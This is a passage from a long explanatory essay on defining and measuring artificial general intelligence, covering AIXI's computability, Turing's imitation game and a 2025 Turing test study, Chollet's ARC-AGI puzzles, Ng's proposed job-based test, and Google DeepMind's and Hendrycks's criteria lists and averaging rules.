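| AIXI eventually acts optimally in every computable environment | False |
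| Some computer program is exactly AIXI | False |

Leike and Hutter showed that the second claim, known as Pareto optimality, is trivial, although it once seemed a substantial result. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that, once their actions differ, gives the first agent the maximum reward forever and the second none. No agent can therefore outperform another in every environment, however badly the other performs in general.

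Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can do so. That theorem does not cover the set of all computable environments. For example, if going left at the start leads to zero reward permanently in one environment and going right does so in another, no single agent can approach the maximum reward in both.

We might ask only that an agent eventually acts as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. AIXI does not always meet even this standard, because it explores too little. BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration, meets a weak version of it for any reference machine, but only by taking actions that it calculates are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where acting optimally is easy because little reward remains. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025)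 mentions another way to add exploration, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts on it for a while. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that another agent, AIQI, eventually comes within a small margin of optimal behaviour if it gives the truth some probability at the start.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that no program is AIXI. If such a program existed, someone could write an environment that contains a copy of it, gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as the copy would, and gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent deviates. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing to act like the copy. But AIXI assigns the environment a fixed positive weight, and its observations never conflict with that environment, so the expected reward from deviating is always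 at least that weight. AIXI should therefore eventually deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it acts like its copy.

On at least some reference machines, no program can find the actions of AIXI as Hutter first defined it, with an unlimited future, even by giving provisional answers that eventually become right. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and it is harder to establish a tie than to find the larger of two different values. A suitable program does exist if we accept actions within a small margin of the best and change how the definition treats environments that may end. But the user can never tell whether the program has run long enough for its current answer to be within that margin.

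### Versions that a computer can run

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each one at most t steps of computation per cycle. It is at least as good as any agent within those limits whose quality it can prove. It still requires an enormous amount of computation, since even a 100-bit limit allows about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs.

Even AIXItl's guarantee that it is as good as the best provable candidate depends on the reference machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action. An agent with this guarantee may be useless if it can prove nothing helpful about the candidates.

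*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes a version of AIXI that can run on an ordinary computer because it replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models. Each model is a tree that predicts the next bit from the last few, and larger trees get less weight. At every point in the tree, the calculation averages two options, stopping there and looking one bit further back. One tree of at most 63 points can therefore combine the predictions of all 458,330 trees that look back up to five bits. To choose an action, the agent simulates a random sample of possible futures instead of examining them all (the Monte Carlo method). The version in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) had some success at simple games, including a form of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

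The guarantee now covers only the smaller set. If one of the trees describes the environment well, the combined prediction will come to do so too. The agent is no longer guaranteed to do well in all computable environments. For example, an agent that looks back five bits cannot learn that its reward depends on something ten bits ago, although a very short program could describe that environment.

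Leike and Hutter point out that if later rewards count for less and less, a computable program can also come as close to the maximum score as we like by using a long enough lookup table of AIXI's first moves. Nobody can write this table without AIXI, and even with only four possible percepts per step, a table for 20 steps would need more than a trillion entries. Such a table would still count as highly intelligent, because the formula does not depend on how an agent works.

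*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defines a system's intelligence density as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its description. A table of 1,000 answers of 10 bits each has a density of about log₂(1,000) / 10,000, or 0.001. A rule with the same description length that could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ independent outputs would have a density of 0.1. The density depends on the chosen domain of inputs and outputs, which the paper presents as a correct feature of intelligence.

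### Bennett's objection

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, thinks the trouble with reference machines comes from a deeper mistake. He calls it "computational dualism", after Descartes's division of mind and body, because it treats software as a mind separate from the hardware it runs on. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) writes the success of a system as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that interprets it, and f₃ is the environment, including the people who decide whether the system has succeeded. Suppose a robot's program sends the signal 1 to move forward. If someone reverses the wiring, the same program drives the robot backwards. Bennett therefore considers any claim about success based on f₁ alone to be subjective.

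Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition gives a partial answer to Bennett, because its agent π can be anything that turns histories into actions, including a person pressing buttons. If we score the robot together with its wiring, π already includes both f₁ and f₂. Bennett is therefore right about claims based on the code alone, but the score does not require us to ignore the hardware. Even knowing every detail of the hardware, however, would not tell us which reference machine should set the weight of each environment, and Leike and Hutter's results support Bennett on this point.

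Like Bach, Bennett also wants a measure to reflect how much data and energy a system needs to adapt. Legg and Hutter disagree. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) scores an algorithm and its hardware together, and replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. That makes the score computable, but someone has to choose the tasks and their weights.

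Bennett's alternative treats body, environment and goals as one system. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and at least one more. This comparison needs no weights, so nobody can reverse it by changing them. However, it often cannot rank two systems. If A can complete only the first of three tasks and B only the other two, neither is more adaptable.

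In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) proposes that a system learning from examples should prefer the "weakest" rule that fits them over the simplest. The weakest rule is the one that rules out the least other behaviour. He reports that this preference improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% in experiments with binary arithmetic. He also proves that no other preference learns from fewer examples if every task is equally likely. But the proof applies within a fixed "abstraction layer", a vocabulary for describing the system and its surroundings, and a different vocabulary gives a different set of equally likely tasks. Bennett can tie the vocabulary to a physical machine, which is less arbitrary than picking a universal Turing machine, but comparing systems with different bodies would still require a common vocabulary.

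### Scoring a real program

Even after we choose a reference machine, we cannot compute exactly how far a particular program falls short of AIXI. Finding an environment's complexity would require knowing which shorter programs eventually describe it and which run forever, and no general procedure can determine this. We do not know AIXI's own score either.

We can sometimes find limits on a program's score. In the earlier example of agents A and B on machine 1, a tester might have measured them in only the first two environments. These have a combined weight of 0.75, and all the weights add up to at most 1, so the untested environments can add at most 0.25 to either score. A's score must lie between 0.45 and 0.70, and B's between 0.375 and 0.625. The ranges overlap, so the tester cannot rank the agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents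 a practical test based on the same general idea of sampling environments.

Such limits are much less useful for the tasks people care about. An environment whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits has a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Whether a program succeeds in that environment has almost no effect on its score, while its performance in a few trivial environments has a large one. Legg and Hutter argue that a very high score would still imply good performance in most simple and moderately complex environments. This may be true, but we cannot infer a high score from success at office work.

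*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defends the score as a continuous measure with AIXI at the top, and suggests that agents can in principle raise their scores with more computing power and data. It adds that with brute-force methods, even steady gains would require very rapidly growing amounts of computing power. A continuous measure has no point at which a program becomes an AGI, so anyone using the formula to declare a program an AGI would have to choose a threshold as well as a reference machine. The human score is one possible threshold, but nobody knows what it is. Legg and Hutter suspect it may not be very high compared with the scores of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

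## The view that behaviour is the evidence

Nobody can yet apply a theory of explanation to a program's code, and nobody can calculate its universal intelligence. But people judge one another's intelligence by talking and working together, without examining each other's brains, and supporters of behavioural testing think we should judge machines in the same way. A behavioural test also does not presuppose how intelligence must work, so a machine can pass it using methods no theorist foresaw.

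### Turing's replacement question

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) makes the classic case for this view. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game, because defining the words by their ordinary use would let an opinion poll settle the matter, which he thought absurd. In the game, a man and a woman, both out of sight, exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part.

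Typing hides appearance and voice, but the interrogator can still raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. His answer for 34,957 plus 70,764 is 105,621, which is 100 too low. He does not comment on the error, but he later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because perfect accuracy would give it away. The game therefore measures how closely a machine resembles a person rather than how often it is right.

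Turing saw that his test could be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by his slow arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might be able to think but fail to pass as human because it thinks very differently from us. Turing called this a very strong objection, but it only matters for machines that fail. He treated success as good evidence of thinking, but did not treat failure as evidence against it.

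He also wanted to admit machines whose makers built them largely by experiment and so cannot satisfactorily describe how they work. Today's neural networks fit this description fairly well. Someone who insists on a theoretical specification would have to withhold judgement on such a machine however well it performed.

### How we judge other people

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, you could only be sure that a machine thinks by being the machine. The same would be true of people, so each of us could conclude that nobody else thinks. Turing said that people usually avoid arguing about this forever by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

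Turing thought that earning this courtesy should take more than a fluent sentence. He noted that examiners already use a version of his game in oral examinations, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote. He imagines an examiner questioning a candidate who has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the candidate says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A recording of the poem could not have kept up this conversation, because each question depends on the previous answer.

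In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that the comparison with people overlooks that we also rely on knowing that other people have human brains and are not reading their answers from a phone. A quick look is enough to tell that fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but it would not be enough if we knew that many people had been making convincing imitations.

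How strongly a passed interview supports general intelligence depends on how often candidates without it also pass. Suppose an examiner thinks a candidate is equally likely to be generally intelligent or not, and that generally intelligent candidates pass 90% of the time. If only 1% of other candidates pass, a pass raises the probability that the candidate is generally intelligent from 50% to about 99%. If engineers have trained the other candidates to sound human and half of them pass, a pass raises it to only about 64%.

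Maudlin is right that the same conversation can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. But behaviour can still be strong evidence, because the examiner can set a harder interview that fewer imitations would pass. Maudlin would not accept any output as sufficient to establish intelligence, since a large enough lookup table could in principle produce it. This is an objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence if such imitations are unlikely.

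### The Turing test study

For decades, programmers tried and failed to build systems that could pass Turing's test. In March 2025, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego released a study in which machines passed. It appeared in a journal the following year as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each judge held two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then had to choose the person. Judges who could not tell the two apart would choose the machine about half the time.

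The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, according to La Nación's *La inteligencia artificial logró hacerse pasar por humana en una prueba clásica*. Each conversation lasted five minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best when the researchers told it to act as an introverted young person familiar with internet culture. Judges then identified it as the human 73% of the time. They identified Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with similar instructions, as the human 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers extended the conversations to 15 minutes, two models stayed above 50%.

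Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with the persona prompt but only 36% without it, although the model and its knowledge were the same. The prompt mainly changed the model's manner, and many judges paid more attention to tone, humour, slang and small errors than to reasoning or knowledge. This explains how a machine could seem human more often than the humans did, and it is a good reason not to read the 73% as a measurement of intelligence.

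Whether GPT-4.5 passed without the persona depends on the standard. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, which means the machine would fool interrogators at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 exceeded this figure, with a rate of 36%. But *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure was a prediction, not the criterion of the test. The criterion was that the interrogator should be wrong as often as in the original game between a man and a woman. Jones and Bergen instead compared the machine with chance, and GPT-4.5 without the persona failed by that standard.

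Other versions of the test give different results. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with a single partner, either a person or a language model with a persona. Players recognised the models 60% of the time. After a model also passed a later three-party test in Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) asked whether the same model would pass in other social settings.

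These results show that machines can hold a convincing short conversation. Jones and Bergen say the results raise questions about how well the test measures intelligence. However, five minutes with an untrained judge is much less demanding than the oral examination Turing described, in which a knowledgeable examiner follows up each answer, so the study weakens the case for casual conversation as a test more than the case for behavioural evidence.

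### The claim that current systems qualify

The most prominent recent defence of behavioural evidence is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Danks and Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test study). It argues that large language models already have general intelligence, and it does not rely on any single test. It starts from the common definition of this as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

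They then removed requirements that no person meets. According to Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, they think general intelligence does not need perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of working, or superhuman ability. It does need breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and more than superficial competence in each. No "bright line" separates having general intelligence from lacking it, but we can still recognise that humans have it and that pocket calculators do not, even though calculators are better at arithmetic.

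Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think leading models have reached the first two, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because very few people make such discoveries. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

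This last comparison is not entirely fair. A person who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly point to the ear in a picture of an animal, so the medal is evidence of many abilities that nobody tested. Machines do not always combine abilities this way. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cites the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, so "ear" might point to a foot. Another contributor expected engineers to fix this within three years. Even if they do, an examiner has to test more abilities in a machine than in a person before drawing the same conclusion.

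Chen and colleagues discuss several objections about abilities that language models are said to lack, including the objection that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent. They reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, writing on Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent because they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss a demand for human motor abilities as bias in favour of humans. The inconsistency disappears if controlling a body is not a cognitive task, but then much depends on what counts as "cognitive".

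Another objection is that language models do not set their own goals. The reply is that an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. Will Conner answers that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. Testers can examine part of this disagreement by assigning a system a long project, like one an employee might run, and checking whether it sets the many smaller goals the project requires. This would not show whether the system could choose its own projects, which is what Deutsch cares about.

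Critics also say that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A tester can check this by asking, for example, what would happen to a glass of water if someone turned it upside down on a space station. This reply treats the system's answers as evidence of a world model, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks, as the philosopher John Searle did, that a system could give all the right answers without understanding them.

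The claim about recombining patterns is hard to test. One contributor to Leiter Reports says that language models only fill in gaps between examples they have seen, and that humans mostly do the same. Another replies that it is hard to tell whether a language model is filling gaps or going beyond its examples, because its training data includes much of the text on the internet. Language data also varies in so many ways at once that almost any new input lies outside the range of earlier inputs in some respect.

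Models also state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues point out that people confidently defend false memories too. One reader replied on Daily Nous that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her answers were likely to be wrong, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. This reply suggests another behavioural test, in which an examiner asks a system how confident it is in each answer and checks whether it is right about 90% of the time when it says 90%.

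### Measuring how a system learns

Language models need far more text to learn a language than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that slow learning need not mean less skill, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This reply works for skills a system already has, but it leaves open how well the system would learn new ones. If both players took up an unfamiliar game, most people would expect the faster learner to be ahead after a month.

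This difference is the basis of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that a high score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, measures skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his view as being that enough training data can give a system skill without any general ability to reason. His own measure accounts for what a system knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

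Suppose three programs each solve 80% of a new kind of puzzle. The first has seen 10 examples and the second has seen 10,000. The third has also seen 10, but its programmer built in the rule behind the puzzles. An ordinary test gives all three the same score. On Chollet's account, the first program shows the most intelligence because it needed the least knowledge and practice to reach that score.

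Chollet's measure is still partly behavioural, since a tester can give a program ten examples and observe how much it improves. But the tester cannot tell from the program's answers whether it had the rule built in or had already practised on similar puzzles. Two programs could give identical outputs for every input and still deserve different scores because of how they came to produce them. Chollet's measure therefore depends on a program's history as well as its behaviour, unlike Legg and Hutter's formula.

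### How quickly the ARC-AGI tests fell

Chollet designed his own test, ARC-AGI-1, to limit the advantage of prior knowledge, and published it with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every shape falls to the bottom. The puzzles require only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret so that developers cannot train on them.

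Language models scored poorly on the test for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, introduced the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The released version of o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2%, and in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. The foundation released a third, interactive version the following month.

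These scores are strong evidence against the claim that language models could never solve unfamiliar puzzles of this kind. It is less clear how well they measure intelligence in Chollet's sense. OpenAI had trained the early o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. The organisers had published these puzzles for training, so using them was not cheating, but under Chollet's definition we should take that experience into account. Firms rarely publish everything they use to train a model, and without this information nobody can calculate how efficiently the model learned. Keeping a test puzzle secret ensures that a model has not seen it, but the model may still have practised on thousands of similar ones.

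### A test based on the universal intelligence formula

Chollet chose puzzles that suit human knowledge. In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had instead tried to turn the idea behind the universal intelligence formula into a practical test for any agent, whether human, animal or machine. The tester generates environments automatically rather than writing the tasks by hand. To make this possible, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced the incomputable measure of complexity with one that also counts running time, and they balanced the rewards so that an agent acting at random should score zero on average.

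The test is called "anytime" because the examiner can stop it at any point and still have an estimate, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. It starts with very simple environments and short time limits. The environments then become more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly. A slow agent and a fast one can therefore take the same test.

In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and co-authors gave a simplified version of this test to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The agents moved between the cells of a small space and tried to collect rewards and avoid penalties. The people and the algorithm got similar scores.

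The result showed that the test missed much of what separates people from simple algorithms. It did not show that Q-learning is about as intelligent as a person, since Q-learning cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey unless someone sets up those tasks for it. The exercises were short and gave people little chance to use language or knowledge of the world. Insa-Cabrera and co-authors themselves questioned their choice of environments and the length of the test.

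We can reject the result only because we already know, from everything else people do, that they are far more capable than Q-learning. This supports Chen and colleagues' point about clear cases, since we used one to find a fault in the test. It also limits what such a test can achieve, because if the test had ranked two unfamiliar machines equally, we might not have noticed the fault.

### A test designed by the judge

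Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, would let a human judge choose the tasks. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test. The candidate gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a browser and video calls. The judge designs several days of work and does not reveal the plan in advance. For instance, the candidate might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

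Ng proposes this test as an alternative to tests with a fixed set of questions. He argues that once developers know the questions, they end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set covers only a narrow part of intelligence. Like Turing, he lets judges ask anything. But he drops the requirement to seem human, because imitating human typing errors had helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test competition. The training period also lets the judge see whether a candidate can learn a job, though not how much it already knew.

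Passing a test on one job would not show that a machine is general. Suppose a system can do 80% of the jobs that people do on a computer, and judges pick jobs at random. It would pass the first test 80% of the time and five in a row about 33% of the time. Judges would need to test it on 14 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or on 29 jobs if it could do 90% of them. Testing would be slow, at several days per job, but a firm or a government could afford it. Real judges do not choose at random, however, and if they all favoured office work that is easy to assess, even 29 passes would be weak evidence about other kinds of work.

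## Judging a system against a list of criteria

Ng would let each judge choose the tasks. In a criterion-based approach, examiners instead list what general intelligence consists of, then check a system against each item. They know when they have tested enough, and if a system falls short they can name the ability it lacks. But they need the right list and a rule for turning many results into one verdict.

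### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an influential early attempt from Google DeepMind to set such criteria, compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should cover both how many tasks a system can do and how well it does them. It should require mental tasks but not physical ones, and the mental tasks should include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if these are harder to score. A system should qualify once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if no one has deployed it. The definition should also grade the stages on the way to AGI instead of naming a single endpoint.

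The remaining principle is to judge capabilities rather than processes. Morris and her co-authors argued that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. They acknowledged in a footnote that research into the inner workings of networks might make it possible to measure processes, which might be relevant to future definitions. Such measurements would weaken their argument about ease of measurement, but not their argument about effects on the world.

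The result is a grid with two columns, for narrow and general systems, and a row for each level of performance. A "No AI" row below these levels covers things like calculators.

| Level | Standard of performance | A narrow system at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
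| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" best matched most earlier definitions. Although ChatGPT wrote short essays competently, they rated it only "Emerging AGI" because it was much weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that they denied current systems any level of AGI. This doesn't quite match their grid, but the name "Emerging AGI" is confusing because systems at that level fall short of what most people mean by AGI.

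The standards compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, and this greatly affects its rating. Suppose 10% of adults know French and a system translates French better than half of them. It is at the median among adults who know French, so it is rated only competent. Among all adults it would be ahead of 95%, because it beats the 90% who know no French and half of the remaining 10%.

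The grid does not specify which tasks make a system general, or how many of them it must pass. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people are not good at everything either. They also wrote that a tester can show that a system is not an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Both statements can be true only if some failures are too few or too minor to count, and the paper sets no limit for this. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. Their alternative, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

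### Later work at Google DeepMind

In January 2026, Morris returned to uneven performance with Altman and colleagues in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They describe leading models as "jagged", because these models match experts on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple, and they propose measuring this unevenness directly. *From AGI to ASI*, published in June, uses AGI to mean roughly the "Competent AGI" of 2023, and judges that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. It also points out that people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance changes over time unless it is tied to a date. It uses the median individual today as its standard.

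The most direct successor to the grid is *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), which lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Examiners would give secret tests of each faculty to a system and, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would report what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, without combining the ten results into one score.

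Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the human median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, which raises the figure, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be only one in eleven. So if a weakness in any one faculty counted against general intelligence, most people would fail too.

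Nobody could yet run the full procedure in March, because there were few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google therefore opened a public contest to build the missing tests, announced on its blog in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

### Ten abilities and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to have the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, and it produces a single number for each system. It takes its list of criteria from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed this theory through factor analysis. They gave many tests to many people, looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well, and treated each group as evidence of one broad ability.

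Kevin McGrew, a leading developer of the theory and a co-author of the definition, counts 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and bases its ten abilities on the rest. Each of the ten is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
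|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the spelling mistakes in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
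| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple arithmetic quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores come from the latest version of the paper; the first version gave GPT-5 a total of 58. Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still discussed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores in November. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore shows little about today's leading systems.

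Anyone may produce a new score, because the definition describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Examiners can use the best tests available at the time, and can reword a question to check that a model hasn't memorised the answer. But two examiners may score the same model differently. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this drawback and leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable.

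### How the rule of combination decides the verdict

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 81%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is 0. An examiner who requires 80% will accept the system using the arithmetic mean and reject it using the geometric mean, even though the test scores are the same.

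The next table adds the harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of 1/score and is stricter still.

| Scores on the ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% on all ten | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 90% on nine, 10% on one | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| 90% on nine, 1% on one | 81% | 57% | 9% |
| 90% on nine, 0% on one | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that it can mislead. In their example, a system scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia and be much less useful than its total suggests, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Brett Reynolds (2025) also objects to the equal weights. Reynolds points out that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still earns nine points for being fast, and asks whether a system that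 retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalises such gaps. It uses a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, and letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%.

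He notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because those puzzles mainly test one of the ten abilities, and two percentages on different scales can be close by coincidence.

The measure also depends on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for a score of zero, since a single zero would otherwise reduce many of the averages to zero. With this substitution, he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, which scored 0% on memory storage. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%, and would have lowered the overall 24% too. Near zero, these averages are extremely sensitive to small improvements. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean in the latest version would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%.

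Fourati mainly argues that abilities depend on one another, so a system with no long-term memory or perception cannot be general however well it does elsewhere. This is plausible for memory, but it doesn't hold for every ability on the list. A person deaf from birth might score zero on auditory processing, which would make their geometric mean 0 even with full marks on everything else. Their arithmetic mean would be 90%, which is also below the 100% that the definition requires, yet nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. An examiner therefore has to know which abilities are essential and which can be replaced by others, and no averaging formula provides this information.

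The score also depends on what counts as one ability. McGrew's 16 abilities include long-term storage and retrieval as a single item, while the definition splits it into two and so gives it 20 points. If storage and retrieval were combined and the resulting nine abilities were weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human intelligence but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, so a program without a body could score at most 50%.

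### Criteria drawn from work

A list of criteria can also come from the jobs people are paid to do. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which a program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress is measured by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Because the test measures the work directly, it doesn't require evidence that a good score on a psychological test, such as one using nonsense words, predicts anything useful.

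A machine's score still depends on whether every occupation counts equally or in proportion to how many people it employs. Many jobs also require a body, so Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an AGI from a machine that could replace nearly all human labour.

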